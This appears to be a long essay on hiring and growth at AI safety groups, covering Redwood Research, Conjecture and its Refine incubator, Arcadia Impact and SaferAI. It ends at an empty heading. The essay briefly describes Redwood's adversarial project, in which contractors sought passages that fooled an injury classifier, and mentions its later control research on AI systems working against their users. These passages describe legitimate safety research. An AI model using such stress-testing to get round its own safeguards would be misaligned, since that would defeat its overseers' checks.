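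The figures aren't quite enough to conclude that half the staff had left in two years, because Omega didn't say how many people Redwood had hired in total or whether the ten departures included people whose trials had ended without an offer. Such rejections are an ordinary part of hiring, unlike layoffs, which are a sign that something went wrong after it.

### Did closed recruitment cause the lack of experience?

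Redwood's leaders Shlegeris and Greenblatt later said in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that the group trained many of its own potential recruits in these years. In December 2021 it brought about 40 people to Berkeley for MLAB, an intensive three-week machine-learning bootcamp. Shlegeris says about 70% of the motivation was to help people who already wanted to do AI safety work get jobs in it and do them better. Greenblatt came to write teaching material and assist in the classes, and stayed on as a researcher.

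Other organizations also hired from Redwood's programmes. A member of ARC Evals, the group that became METR, commented that the programmes were ARC Evals' largest single source of hires, accounting for three employees and two people then on trial. Such programmes produce people who care about the mission and have learned the basics, but are much less likely to produce someone who has led machine-learning projects for ten years.

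So the first step in Omega's argument is plausible, but Redwood would probably have struggled to find senior people even if it had advertised everywhere. One commenter pointed out that they are among the scarcest people in the field, so it is odd to blame one employer for not having them. Omega conceded that only a handful of people had deep experience of both alignment and machine learning. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that Redwood was also competing for several of the same recruits with Anthropic, then a new AI company.

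Pay made this harder. Omega estimated that a junior or mid-level research engineer earned $150,000 to $250,000 a year at Redwood and $200,000 to $500,000 at a for-profit lab. But they argued that Redwood could easily have afforded more experienced staff, at $200,000 to $300,000 for a senior person. By these figures, a senior researcher with an industry offer might have had to take a large pay cut, and the people most willing to do that are those who already share the mission.

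Omega also said that Redwood had let go some of its more experienced machine-learning staff. If so, Redwood had recruited such people but failed to keep them, which is a different problem from never meeting them. One commenter saw no bias in the dismissals, arguing that employers learn far more about people from working with them than from their CVs. Alternatively, the managers may not have known how to use experienced people. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what those employees did at Redwood.

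The critique is more convincing on how outsiders came to hear of Redwood. Redwood kept much of its research internal, and much of the rest appeared only on the Alignment Forum, which few machine-learning researchers outside the community read. Academic conferences had accepted two of its papers. Omega guessed that writing up a project takes 10 to 20% of the total effort, and argued that doing it more often would attract senior engineers. Researchers who have never come across an organization's work are unlikely to apply there, even if it welcomes outsiders.

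### Is a doctorate good evidence of research ability?

Omega judged experience mostly by years and degrees. Redwood's most experienced machine-learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI. Omega considered this equivalent to having just finished a PhD, the usual minimum for a research scientist at most major AI labs. Shlegeris had three years of software engineering and two at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose research had little in common with modern machine learning. Thomas had a physics PhD and had published some machine-learning papers while earning it. An employee with a PhD in machine learning had recently left.

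Several commenters thought this was a poor way to measure ability. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, called many PhD requirements "gatekeeping nonsense" and the degree only an OK proxy for skill. He said he would respect someone who had spent four years at a top lab straight out of university notably more than someone with a new PhD. Omega replied that PhDs are common at the big labs, but conceded that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic have PhDs in mathematics or physics, and that a decent number at OpenAI have no PhD.

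A commenter who had interviewed many machine-learning engineers said that a candidate with a new PhD can probably search the literature and take in a paper quickly, but may never have written code that had to last longer than one publication. Asking which skills a credential signals is more useful than asking whether the credential is good or bad. Here, the commenter's description partly supports Omega, which accused Redwood of neglecting to search the literature.

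Although Nanda had doubts about doctorates, he agreed that Redwood should give more weight to machine-learning experience when hiring. He felt this most strongly about its work on making models robust to attack, where a large academic field already existed. But in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, he thought conventional experience could even teach people to pick unhelpful problems.

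The most informative reply about an individual came from Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood part-time. He judged Shlegeris a stronger researcher than most people with machine-learning PhDs, and on a par with a research scientist at a top university. This led some of Omega's contributors to revise their opinion of Shlegeris. The comment served as a public reference from someone who could compare him with many other young researchers, and it counted for more than a line on a CV. As an adviser, though, Steinhardt had some stake in Redwood's reputation.

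He did, however, describe Shlegeris as weaker than that group at experimental machine learning, though very strong conceptually. He thought Shlegeris would do best working with a good experimentalist or with more experience himself. Omega recommended something similar for the whole organization.

### The adversarial training project

Omega's main example of an avoidable failure was Redwood's first big project, which aimed to train away one kind of bad behaviour almost completely. A language model continued snippets of fan fiction, and a second model, called a classifier, had to reject any continuation in which someone was injured. In a process called adversarial training, contractors looked for passages that fooled the classifier, and Redwood retrained it on what they found.

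The system became somewhat harder to fool, but the project fell well short of its goal. Redwood's staff wrote in September 2022 that they still saw failures in randomly sampled text, when no one was trying to trick it.

Omega called this outcome "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to protect classifiers from hostile inputs, with little success. On one standard test, the best image classifiers still got fewer than half their answers right when an attacker made barely noticeable changes to the picture. Redwood had chosen a harder version of the problem, in which the attacker could write anything. Omega thought a more thorough literature review and conversations with specialists would have saved considerable time and money.

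Steinhardt worried that this standard would make any ambitious programme look bad. He argued that after a failure someone can always explain why it was obvious, and said people had advised him against many of his own most successful projects for the same reason. He liked the problem Redwood had chosen. He thought a random machine-learning researcher would have called it infeasible, but he wouldn't have counted that as a reason to stop.

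His complaint was about speed. He had advised on the follow-up work, which Redwood gave up on after several months, and he thought one or two months should have been enough. He said part of the delay came from not knowing the literature. At one point the team was stuck for a few weeks on a version of a standard problem. Omega answered that they had never meant to criticize the choice of problem and changed their text to make this clear.

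This is probably the best evidence for the middle of Omega's argument, because it comes from someone who knew the work and was broadly on Redwood's side. But it supports a weaker claim than the original. Missing knowledge delayed the team by weeks and perhaps months, but Steinhardt didn't think it doomed the project.

Other specialists disagreed about what the literature implied. One commenter thought image classifiers were the wrong comparison and pointed to perhaps a hundred earlier papers on text, but considered the approach underexplored and was glad Redwood had tried it. Nanda noted that Redwood only wanted to eliminate failures in which the model understood that someone was getting hurt. At the start, he had found it plausible that Redwood could achieve this narrower goal, although the distinction didn't stay clear in practice. If experienced people disagreed this much in hindsight,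 a senior hire in 2021 might well have told Redwood to go ahead.

The leaders' later verdict is harsher than Steinhardt's. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say the project went "surprisingly badly" and had little influence on later research. Around six people worked on it at first, then four. Shlegeris now thinks they should have expected to be bad at their first machine-learning paper and picked something that took a month. A failure would then have lost them little time, and they would have learned from going through the whole process once. Someone who had already led such projects might have given them this advice.

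He also regrets that the first write-up made the work sound more successful than it was. Redwood published a correction after readers complained. Shlegeris connects the overstatement with recruitment. Redwood wanted to become the obvious place for AI safety researchers to go, and he felt pressure to project strength because Anthropic was also pitching to the same people. He now thinks Redwood should have relied on a reputation for accuracy and attracted people who cared about it.

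### Interpretability and the REMIX programme

According to Omega, Redwood's lack of senior researchers led to at least two needlessly disruptive changes of direction. Omega gave Redwood some credit for changing course, since many academic labs stay with a mediocre agenda for years, but thought Redwood should have tested its plans on a wider group of researchers before hiring people to carry them out.

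The first change doesn't quite fit the argument. According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, Redwood's leaders believed by late 2021 that the adversarial project had gone pretty well, so they weren't reacting to a failure when they added interpretability as a second line of research. Shlegeris now admits that they were too optimistic.

Redwood did not make the decision alone. Researchers at Anthropic had shared unpublished interpretability work with it, and Christiano thought the direction was reasonable. Shlegeris also believed the work suited his talent for mathematical ideas, which he now considers a bad reason to commit an organization to it. Redwood did consult experts, but they were in or near its own circle. This fits Omega's advice to consult more widely better than it fits their complaint about missing credentials.

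During 2022 the team developed a way to score how well an explanation accounted for a model's behaviour. Explanations that other people had published got disappointing scores. Greenblatt says the literature had made researchers' understanding look better than it was. He also blames the team's own judgement about which ideas to pursue and when to drop them. A more experienced recruit might have improved that judgement, but might also have added to the team's overconfidence in the published work if they had come from the same literature and believed it.

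Meanwhile, Redwood expanded in the winter of 2022–23 through REMIX, a temporary programme that brought in what Omega described as 30 to 50 junior staff to work on interpretability. Omega gathered from conversations that many projects had too little mentoring and failed in predictable ways. They also said Redwood didn't intend to continue this research for more than another six months, which made them doubt that the programme had been worth running.

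The later account strongly supports the point about timing. Shlegeris and Greenblatt agree that Redwood had become more pessimistic about interpretability by then, and Greenblatt says this was already true before REMIX began. The leaders had taken on dozens of people for an agenda they were starting to doubt. Shlegeris remembers wondering whether the work made sense during the programme's week off, in about December 2022.

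The complaint about mentoring has less evidence behind it because it rests on conversations that nobody else can check. It is still believable given the numbers. If 10 to 15 researchers shared the supervision of 30 to 50 newcomers equally, each would have had between two and five of them, and few of those researchers were senior. Whether this exceeded Redwood's supervision capacity depends on what the programme was for. A course can succeed as training even if most of its projects produce nothing useful, and two commenters highly praised the teaching at MLAB, the earlier bootcamp.

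Omega estimated that 25 to 30% of Redwood's spending went on scaling up projects before it had an agenda it was confident in. They noted that this was easier to defend while the field seemed to have more money than it could use, before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022. One commenter compared Redwood with venture-backed start-ups, which typically get about $2 million for their first year or two and about $10 million for the next stage, and warned against hiring quickly before senior managers are in place. Lee and Kim's finding that start-ups that scale early fail more often suggests the same caution, though Redwood survived.

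Thomas, the chief executive, accepted part of the criticism in a comment under the post but had important disagreements with other parts. He agreed that Redwood produced too little research, and attributed this in substantial part to the wrong organizational shape and weak management practices. According to Omega, he also wrote that people at Open Philanthropy had raised the idea of scaling up, and that he now considered scaling up a mistake. He mainly blamed how Redwood managed people after they arrived, while Omega started with whom Redwood recruited.

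### Layoffs and dismissals

Omega wrote that Redwood let several people go after each change of direction. This last step in their argument is believable, since a person hired for interpretability experiments may have little to do once the experiments stop. But the same post also describes departures unrelated to research plans. Omega had heard of multiple cases in which Redwood dismissed people, sometimes with little warning, when their work had suffered after a personal difficulty or a conflict. They also described a high rate of burnout, which they attributed partly to management. They thought another cause might be the kind of people Redwood recruited, many of whom expected an AI catastrophe soon.

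One former employee wrote publicly that they had joined Redwood expecting an awesome experience and had an awful one, mainly because of the abrupt dismissals and lack of support that Omega described. They hadn't known that the same thing had happened to others, and took some comfort from learning it. The forum's moderators added a reminder that anyone can create an anonymous account and make uncorroborated claims, and said they were starting to add this note to all such comments.

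Another person reported that Redwood had ended their short-term contract by automated email, and that several staff hadn't replied when they asked whether they had lost the job. They considered this uncharacteristic and remained optimistic about Redwood. After talking to Shlegeris, they added that it had been a communication problem.

These comments make it more likely that Redwood treated some people badly, although the former employee may have been one of Omega's sources, so their comment may not be independent confirmation. Nothing in them links the departures to closed recruitment, and an organization that hired entirely from universities could also dismiss people by automated email. Omega had heard that Redwood was already changing the research team's management and starting to give people feedback or two months' notice.

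### Trials lasting several months

Redwood used work trials before offering full-time jobs. Omega considered this normal for organizations connected with effective altruism, but said trials at these organizations usually last weeks. Omega had heard of several at Redwood that went on for months, with the longest lasting four. Several people on work trials had found the pressure and uncertainty of constant evaluation stressful.

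Omega didn't want Redwood to abandon trials. They conceded that a trial is one of the more reliable ways for both sides to judge fit, and so might be justified despite its drawbacks. Older personnel research, however, rates job tryouts as less valid than work samples. Omega asked Redwood to standardize the length of trials and keep them as short as practical, tell people what it expected of them, review their work formally, and consider making offers sooner.

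A fixed length seems the most useful of these suggestions. An employer who is still unsure after two months can otherwise extend the trial in the hope that a third will settle it. The candidate has little power to object and can't easily look for another job without seeming uncommitted. If the research agenda changes in the meantime, the candidate may be rejected for reasons unrelated to their ability.

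It is less clear how common the long trials were. Omega didn't say how many people had gone through a trial at Redwood, how long a typical one lasted or how many ended in a job. One four-month trial shows that Redwood had no firm limit below four months, but not that a new applicant should have expected a trial that long.

### People who stayed away

Omega knew of at least four people who had left Redwood, considered leaving, or turned down work there because of its culture and lack of diversity, mainly of gender. Omega believed that Redwood's leaders didn't see either as a priority. Redwood told Omega privately that it disagreed.

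Four is a minimum, and it combines an employee who resigned with one who only considered it. Omega also had no way to count people who never applied. If a homogeneous team deters candidates who would be in the minority, it stays homogeneous, and recruiting through friends strengthens the effect. More than ten people made similar complaints about Constellation, describing pressure to conform or defer to others, for instance in lunch conversations. The ARC Evals employee who praised Redwood's programmes, a woman, said she had never felt she needed to defer, but added that she was sometimes oblivious to things that bothered other people.

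### Comparing Redwood with other groups

Omega compared Redwood with other research groups on funding and output, but not on hiring. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley received about $3 million a year and had 24 full-time-equivalent research staff, about half of whom worked on catastrophic risks. Omega estimated that Redwood had 3.5 times as much funding, but didn't believe it produced 3.5 times as much. University groups pay students $40,000 to $50,000 a year, so much of the gap in cost comes from salaries.

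Omega's other comparison rather undermines the case for senior staff. It judged Redwood's best interpretability paper no more impressive than two papers from elsewhere. Two independent researchers did most of the work on one of these and two PhD students wrote the other, and none of them were senior. Nanda, who led the first paper, thought the comparison unfair to Redwood because Omega had picked some of the best work from outside Redwood. He also clarified that Steinhardt, the paper's senior author, joined only after Nanda had done the core research, and mainly helped write it up.

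To find out whether closed recruitment harmed Redwood, someone would need to compare it with groups of similar age and funding that hired more openly and worked on equally hard problems. There may be too few such groups. One anonymous critique can establish only that certain things happened at least once, such as the four-month trial, and that several people were unhappy about how Redwood treated them. The claims that Redwood's leaders have since confirmed, above all those about the early project and the doubts around REMIX, deserve more confidence than those that rest on private conversations. How often people had bad experiences and whether different recruits would have done better research are still open questions.

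Redwood has since turned mainly to studying how people can use powerful AI systems safely even if the systems are working against them. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say its first paper on the subject took two or three people about four months, and Greenblatt thinks many projects are slow because too many people work on them. Greenblatt had come to Redwood through MLAB, so at least one recruit from its own pipeline became central to its research, though by then he and Shlegeris also had two years of mistakes to learn from. The follow-up paper took 16 or 17 months, and for part of that time only one person worked on it full-time.

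## Conjecture's early growth, as its critics and its founders described it

Conjecture, a London company, is the most fully documented public example of an AI safety group that hired before it had experienced research managers or a settled direction. In June 2023 Omega, the anonymous authors who had earlier criticized Redwood, published a long critique arguing, among other things, that Conjecture had grown too quickly given how little it had produced. In a November 2022 post, the founders had admitted that most of their work had made no real progress. They didn't blame hiring for this, and they advertised for more staff in the same post.

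### How fast the company grew

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture as a for-profit company. Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built and publicly released large language models. According to Omega, Conjecture also recruited heavily from the EA community and raised about $10 million in 2022, mainly from venture capitalists.

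Published headcounts for Conjecture's early team differ. In *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the first eight months, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) counted three founders and five early employees in March 2022. In an anniversary post with the same main title, Leahy (2024) remembered a "chaotic group of 7".

| Who counted | Early headcount | Later headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Leahy and colleagues | 8 in March 2022 | none given |
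| Omega | 4 in late 2021 | at least 22 by June 2023 |
| Leahy | 7 at the start | 20 in February 2024 |

The figures differ partly because Omega started counting a few months before the company considers itself to have formed. Omega also took the figure of 22 from LinkedIn, where people who have left may still appear as employees. Growth was fast from either starting point. Headcount grew 2.75 times in about 15 months if counted from eight people to 22, or 5.5 times in about a year and a half if counted from Omega's four. These are net figures, so if Conjecture replaced people who left, it hired more people than the increase in headcount.

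The founders wanted to keep growing. Their retrospective advertised at least nine posts, including ones for research engineers, a security lead and a machine-learning engineering lead. Omega believed that growth slowed in 2023 mainly because the company couldn't raise enough money for its plans. If so, the slowdown wasn't mainly due to a judgement about how many people the founders could manage. Omega removed figures for the planned expansion from its draft after Conjecture complained about the use of confidential discussions, so it isn't publicly known how large the company meant to become.

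### The argument for staying small

Omega thought most of Conjecture's public research was of low quality, and that all of it together wouldn't meet the standard of a workshop paper, which is lower than that of a full conference paper. On that view, Conjecture was comparable to a start-up that hasn't yet found a product people want. For a research group, the equivalent of that product is an agenda that other researchers find exciting. The usual advice to a start-up at that stage is to keep the team small, and the studies of early scaling support this.

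They then argued that alignment research is harder to scale than an ordinary start-up because feedback is weak. A company with a bad product soon notices that nobody is buying it, but a research group can spend a year on an agenda without learning whether the work would make an advanced AI system safer. If the group hires ten more people before it knows, they may only produce more work in the wrong direction.

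Omega also thought Conjecture would very likely want to make a major change of direction within a few years, and that each new hire would make this harder. As a team grows, its leaders spend more time on management. Some staff get stuck on the wrong project, and others defend a project because it is theirs. A researcher who joined to do interpretability, for example, has professional reasons to keep believing in it.

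The weakest part of the argument is Omega's remark that they couldn't think of any organization that had scaled successfully before finding product-market fit. They don't seem to have searched for examples systematically.

Omega advised Conjecture to freeze junior hiring until it had a research direction that it and others in the field were excited about. In the meantime, Conjecture could still make a few senior hires, such as experienced research engineers and people who had managed large teams. Omega estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products. They suggested concentrating on one area, such as technical research, and keeping the product and governance teams lean. More tentatively, they suggested that Conjecture shrink before growing again.

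The distinction between junior and senior hires makes sense, because a junior researcher needs supervision and a good senior one provides it. But the advice is hard to follow in a field with a shortage of supervisors. Conjecture had tried to recruit two technical leads seven months earlier, so the two sides may have disagreed less about senior staff than about whether to keep hiring juniors while looking for them.

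### How many people each founder might have managed

Omega described the leadership as stretched thin but gave no figures on who reported to whom. If the 22 staff included the three founders, the founders could have managed at most 19 people, or six or seven each. In March 2022 they would have had at most five employees to manage, or one or two each. If they managed everyone else in both periods, the number of people per founder would have grown almost fourfold while the company grew less than threefold, because the number of founders stayed the same.

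Six or seven direct reports is normal for someone whose main job is management, but Conjecture's founders were also choosing research directions and raising money, and Leahy was meeting policymakers and giving interviews. If each report needed two hours a week, a founder would spend 12 to 14 hours a week on supervision, about a third of a 40-hour week, compared with about three hours in March 2022.

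The real supervisory load was almost certainly lighter, because the company had people with management experience. Alfour, one of the founders, had been chief executive of Marigold, a larger company than Conjecture, with over 30 staff, that developed infrastructure for the cryptocurrency Tezos. The chief of staff had worked on staffing and team culture at McKinsey and had similar experience at Meta. Adam Shimi led the epistemology research team, which studied how people should try to solve the alignment problem. If the chief of staff and two team leads had shared the supervision equally with the founders, each of the six would have had about three reports.

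This makes it misleading to say that Conjecture had no experienced managers. Omega claimed only that the founders had limited experience scaling a research organization, and acknowledged that Alfour's background was the most relevant. Leahy had two years of professional machine-learning experience, and he and Black had learned about organizing researchers mainly at EleutherAI, whose lack of organization was one reason they founded a company. Managing software developers is some preparation for managing researchers, but it is usually much easier to tell whether software works than whether a research idea is good.

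### What the founders admitted and how the company replied

The founders had already largely conceded Omega's point about the quality of their results. Leahy and colleagues wrote that most of their efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". Their main interpretability paper proposed a new basic unit for describing what neural networks represent, but they judged its practical use so far to be negligible. Months of work on language models had led to one main post, which described such models as simulators of many possible characters. The post was popular, but more experienced alignment researchers didn't find it helpful.

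They attributed these results to how they had worked. They had polished papers for too long, partly to avoid embarrassing themselves. Senior staff had spent much more time than expected on fundraising, and for a few months the company had shaped its research to be easier for funders to understand. This is some evidence that the leaders' time was scarce. They were raising money partly to expand, so growth may have been taking up their research time before the new staff arrived.

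The founders responded by concentrating on one unifying agenda. They still thought a larger portfolio of ideas would give them a better chance, but said they lacked the resources for one. They also replaced long projects with short ones, and said the interpretability team had learned more in the last two months than in the first six. This was their own impression, and they gave no measure of it, but if they are right, changing how the team worked helped more than several months of hiring had.

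Readers of the retrospective were mostly friendly. Ben Pace, whose Bay Area offices the team had visited, said Conjecture was far more competent and focused on alignment than he had expected. But he worried that a profitable product might take three to five years of concentrated effort, during which alignment work would suffer. Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher, praised the post's candour and thought some of the mistakes were fixable and others more fundamental. Alex Flint was less sure that speed helped. He said real progress in alignment seems to have come from people who thought about the problem for a long time, and asked how the team chose a topic for each two-week sprint.

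Conjecture's reply to Omega was much less conciliatory than its retrospective. After seeing a draft of the critique, the company called it a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. It objected that the critique lacked balance, attacked strategies the company had already abandoned, and relied on private conversations. It said most of the content came from confidential discussions in August 2022 with the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund connected with FTX, and about 15 people who recommended grants for it. Omega denied this, saying over 90% of the critique rested on public information and their own impressions.

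In its reply, Conjecture again agreed that its research output had been weak, but it didn't explain how it managed its staff or defend the pace of hiring. Conjecture offered to debate its strategy in public, but Omega said they didn't have the capacity, so neither side tested the argument about growth against the other's information.

### The case for testing more ideas

As Omega understood it, Conjecture wanted to scale because it had done well for its age and because a larger team could test more ideas and get more feedback on them. Omega disagreed on both points. They thought groups with similar experience and much less money had done better, and that adding people wouldn't improve the quality of the research.

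Most of those who argued the other side were commenters. One, who had spoken to current and former employees, said that Conjecture was doing hits-based research, in which most projects come to nothing and a few matter a lot. On this view, early output is a poor measure of a team, and it is fairer to judge how the team chooses its projects and reacts when they fail. He thought Conjecture had reacted sensibly by moving to shorter projects. Some of these had taken about three people two weeks and had led independent researchers he knew to change what they worked on.

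Omega replied that they liked hits-based research too, but that funders need some way to judge an organization and should count the cost of the misses as well as the value of the hits. They considered $10 million and a team of twenty at the higher end of what anyone should commit to speculative research.

This disagreement depends partly on how much each project's chance of success falls as supervision becomes thinner. If each project independently has a 5% chance of an important result, four projects have a 19% chance of producing at least one and twelve have a 46% chance, which is a good reason to expand. But if thin supervision cuts each project's chance to about 1.7%, twelve projects do no better than the original four. Weak feedback also makes it harder to recognize an important result. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones at Conjecture or anywhere else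 in the field.

The same commenter understood that only about eight people had worked on Conjecture's public research, and not all of them all the time. He meant this as a defence, because it made the output per person look better. It also suggests that much of the growth did not go into testing research ideas in public. The other staff may have been building software, developing products, running the office or doing research kept secret under the company's policy on dangerous information.

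Others thought Conjecture needed a large team for its new agenda. One said that staying slightly behind the most advanced AI models, as the company intended, takes a lot of engineering. Another thought it needed more staff and money than it had. Someone replying to the first person doubted that Conjecture could stay that close using cognitive emulation, and feared that fast hiring would weaken its culture and its ability to keep secrets.

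Omega also advised job seekers to prefer most other AI safety organizations, partly because Conjecture's leaders were too inexperienced and busy to be good mentors. The commenter who had talked to employees reported that the employees expected to learn more there for a career in alignment than on a Google team working on something else. People tend to speak well of a job they chose, but unlike Omega, the employees knew firsthand what the mentoring was like. Omega then revised their advice to say that Conjecture might be the best option for a small number of people, provided they were excited by its agenda and able to work independently with limited mentorship.

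### Departures and the change of agenda

By 2023 Conjecture had moved to an agenda called cognitive emulation, which aims to build AI systems that work through a task in steps resembling human reasoning, so that people can control them and check what they do. According to Leahy, the first rough ideas came in late summer 2022 and became clearer around the end of that year, but the company needed another year of work to be certain. He described the time before as broad exploration with many months of dead ends. Most of the staff Omega counted had joined in 2022, so Conjecture probably recruited many of them before it knew what they would be working on two years later.

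Several researchers left around the time the company turned to cognitive emulation. The two who published the simulators post together as janus left in late 2022. Many of the interpretability researchers left after the change, including Lee Sharkey, who had worked on the main interpretability paper. One commenter heard that another senior researcher had left shortly before Omega published, and took it as a sign of high turnover. Leahy later wrote that the company had hired and fired "great people", but did not say how many.

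Early hiring probably contributed to these departures. If the founders had waited for a settled agenda, they would have hired fewer interpretability specialists and so had fewer to lose. But a team of six could lose its specialists in the same way, so this concerns whom Conjecture hired more than how many. There is also no public account of why most of these people left. Some may have disagreed with the new agenda, and others may have had better offers.

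The events fit only part of what Omega predicted. They had expected a larger team to resist a change of direction, yet Conjecture changed direction with about twenty staff. It seems to have lost people who knew the old work as a result.

In February 2024, Leahy described Conjecture as a 20-person company that was fully committed to cognitive emulation and had its first business customers. In July 2026, the newest article listed beside Leahy's post on the company's site was a product roadmap from December 2024. This doesn't show that Conjecture has closed or shrunk, since companies stop blogging for many reasons. But the public evidence about the results of its early hiring effectively ends in 2024.

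### Refine and the search for original thinkers

During the same months of 2022, Conjecture also ran Refine, an incubator for independent researchers that Adam Shimi organized. Refine paid participants about $3,000 a month after tax, plus housing and travel, to spend three months in London developing their own research agendas. Participating did not make them Conjecture staff, and they didn't have to work on the company's ideas. Shimi wanted conceptual researchers, who approach alignment mainly through theory and argument, and he wanted their agendas to be radically different from existing ones.

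Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* argues that newcomers to the field need help for two reasons. Many believe they must first master mathematics and philosophy or have a background in machine learning, although much good conceptual work uses only the basics. Those who do start on their own have trouble getting any feedback, because it comes mainly from other researchers and newcomers usually don't know any.

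The selection process included a work task, but Shimi was looking for personal traits more than skills. He wanted people who were "relentlessly resourceful", a phrase he took from the investor Paul Graham, and who were curious about subjects that alignment researchers seldom discuss. He thought previous alignment experience would help people learn faster, but might also limit which ideas they considered sensible.

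Five people took part in Refine. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi reported that two were pursuing their own research ideas, though neither idea was radically different from established approaches, and a third was still developing one. The fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt they needed more skills before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored the programme at zero out of five against his original goal.

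He partly blamed recruitment. Refine had advertised on various EA and rationalist websites and chat groups, and its applicants were alike in many ways. He wrote that there was no chance of ending up with a linguist or a sociologist. This is unusually direct evidence that recruiting through the community limits the range of applicants, because it comes from the person who did the recruiting, and he was looking specifically for people who thought differently but could only choose among those who applied.

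Shimi also thought he should have selected more strictly for four traits: wanting to start on conceptual alignment as soon as possible, coping with the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generating one's own ideas, and making mistakes and learning from them. Most participants did well on most of these, but each had at least one to improve. Only one of the four concerns originality, and none concerns technical skill. His list suggests that unusual ideas are of little use to an independent researcher who can't also persist with them, test them and give up the bad ones.

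The results don't settle whether an employer should select for originality or for skill. Shimi had no comparison group of people chosen for their technical ability, and his programme differed from others in several ways at once. He also blamed the teaching, which he thought should have included more structured exercises and an early survey of existing research. There were only five participants, and even if one in five normally succeeded, about a third of cohorts that size would have no successes. He judged them only weeks after they finished, though a radically new agenda might take years to develop.

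By other measures Refine went well. The participants wrote around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all of them said they would highly recommend the programme. Shimi got what he called a "crash course in management", so here too the person in charge was learning to manage on the job. He decided against a second cohort, partly because he thought MATS was already doing a great job of training new researchers. He had also come to doubt the goal of producing new researchers, because it left them to work out how to solve alignment, and he preferred to work on that with his own team.

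## Founders' and employers' own reports on how they hired

Few founders have written about recruitment as frankly as Shimi did when he scored Refine at zero out of five, but several employers have published enough detail to compare their methods. They disagree most about how quickly they can judge a candidate, and much of that disagreement seems to depend on whether they already know what good work in the job looks like.

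### Arcadia Impact's paid research proposal

The most detailed recent account is *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (June 2026), by Andrew Draganov, research lead of Arcadia Impact's new alignment team. He describes hiring seven researchers to start at the same time. The team paid 50 applicants about $200 each to write a research proposal in four hours, then graded the proposals without knowing who had written them.

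The test cost about $10,000, at $50 an hour for 200 hours of applicants' time. If all seven hires came from those 50 people, Arcadia spent roughly $1,400 and used 29 applicant hours for each researcher it hired. Grading the proposals at 20 minutes each would add about 17 hours. Two-week trials for five candidates would have taken 400 hours.

Each proposal covered a research gap, an approach to it and a plan for sharing the results. Draganov thinks writing one resembles what researchers do now that they have tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. If AI tools write more of the code, a researcher's choice of experiment matters more. But applicants don't have to carry out their proposals, so the test can't show how they react when an experiment fails. Asking for a research gap also favours people who already follow the field, since a newcomer would spend some of the four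 hours finding out what others have done.

Even when grading is anonymous, one grader may be stricter than another. ERA, a summer fellowship for new researchers that took 31 people from 631 applications, concluded after its selection round that the same person should mark every applicant's answer to a given question.

Draganov found the work test and the references the most informative parts of the process. He thinks he could have judged raw research ability about as well from these alone. He used interviews mostly to check whether people would fit in, and says he wasted a lot of time chasing leads.

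His ranking of the methods is plausible, but he had little to check it against. He compared the test with his overall opinion of each candidate, which the test had helped to form. When he wrote, he and his colleagues had spent about four months building the team, so they couldn't yet know whose research would turn out well. Even in a few years, it will be hard to judge how well the scores predict performance from seven people who all scored highly.

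Hiring seven people at once also meant accepting lower-ranked applicants. Under the simple selection model from earlier, with a validity of 0.33, the top seven of 50 applicants would on average perform about 0.5 standard deviations above the pool's mean, compared with 0.74 for the top scorer alone.

One reader asked for a copy of the test, hoping to show people who want to work in AI safety what a practical problem looks like and how an employer grades it. Draganov didn't want to publish it in full because another organization might use it as a timed test, and applicants might have had months to prepare. Their scores would then no longer measure what they could do in four hours. He offered to share the test and the grading guide privately with people who run interviews.

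His concern is reasonable, but newcomers can't use a private test to find out what an employer considers good work. People with friends at Arcadia can probably get a better idea. Once an employer has written a replacement, it could publish the old test with a few graded answers.

### SaferAI's chain of recommendations

Arcadia's test could only sort people who had already applied. SaferAI's internal memo on recruitment covers how to find candidates in the first place. The main method it describes is to ask a strong person for the best person they know, then keep asking each new person the same question. The writer took the idea from Sam Altman and was sceptical at first, but now adds a line to recruitment emails asking for other names even if the recipient isn't interested in the job. Many people who don't want to move have still taken a call and suggested others.

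The memo recommends asking for names on a call or over coffee, because people answering an email don't stop to think of any. It also recommends asking about a specific skill, such as which of the risk modellers they have worked with is best at spotting strategic questions and building a research agenda around them. This limits the answer to people whose work they have seen for themselves, whereas someone asked for the best risk-modelling researcher they know may name a famous one.

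The chain can spread quickly. If each conversation produces three new names and half of those people agree to talk, each round of conversations is 1.5 times as large as the one before, and after four rounds one first contact has led to about twelve more conversations. Eventually people start repeating names SaferAI has already heard. Once a conversation produces fewer than two new names on average, the rounds start to shrink.

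Whether a chain of referrals reaches people outside the EA and rationalist communities depends on whom people name and where the chain starts. As an invented example, suppose insiders name an outsider 10% of the time, while outsiders name another outsider 80% of the time. In the fourth round, about 25% of the people named will be outsiders if the first contact was an insider, compared with about 49% if the first contact was an outsider. With enough rounds, the share would approach a third from either start, but a small employer will usually fill the post long before then, so the first few contacts matter a lot.

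The starting points SaferAI suggests are mostly within AI safety. They include its employees' contacts, MATS, Constellation, Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the career-advice organizations Successif and 80,000 Hours. For a risk-modelling post, SaferAI could also start with someone who models risk for an insurer or a nuclear regulator. The first three people they recommended would probably be new to everyone at SaferAI.

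The method also assumes that people can recognize someone better than themselves. A commenter on *How to Hire a Team*, a general guide by Gretta Duleba, thinks that people can tell when someone is about twice as good as they are, but can hardly distinguish that from ten times as good. If so, the chain may lead to better people in small steps, and a founder who knows little about a skill should start with someone who has it.

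The writer cites the many calls and names the method has produced as evidence that it works, but doesn't say how many of those people SaferAI hired or how they compared with people who answered an advertisement.

### Open Philanthropy's three-month trials

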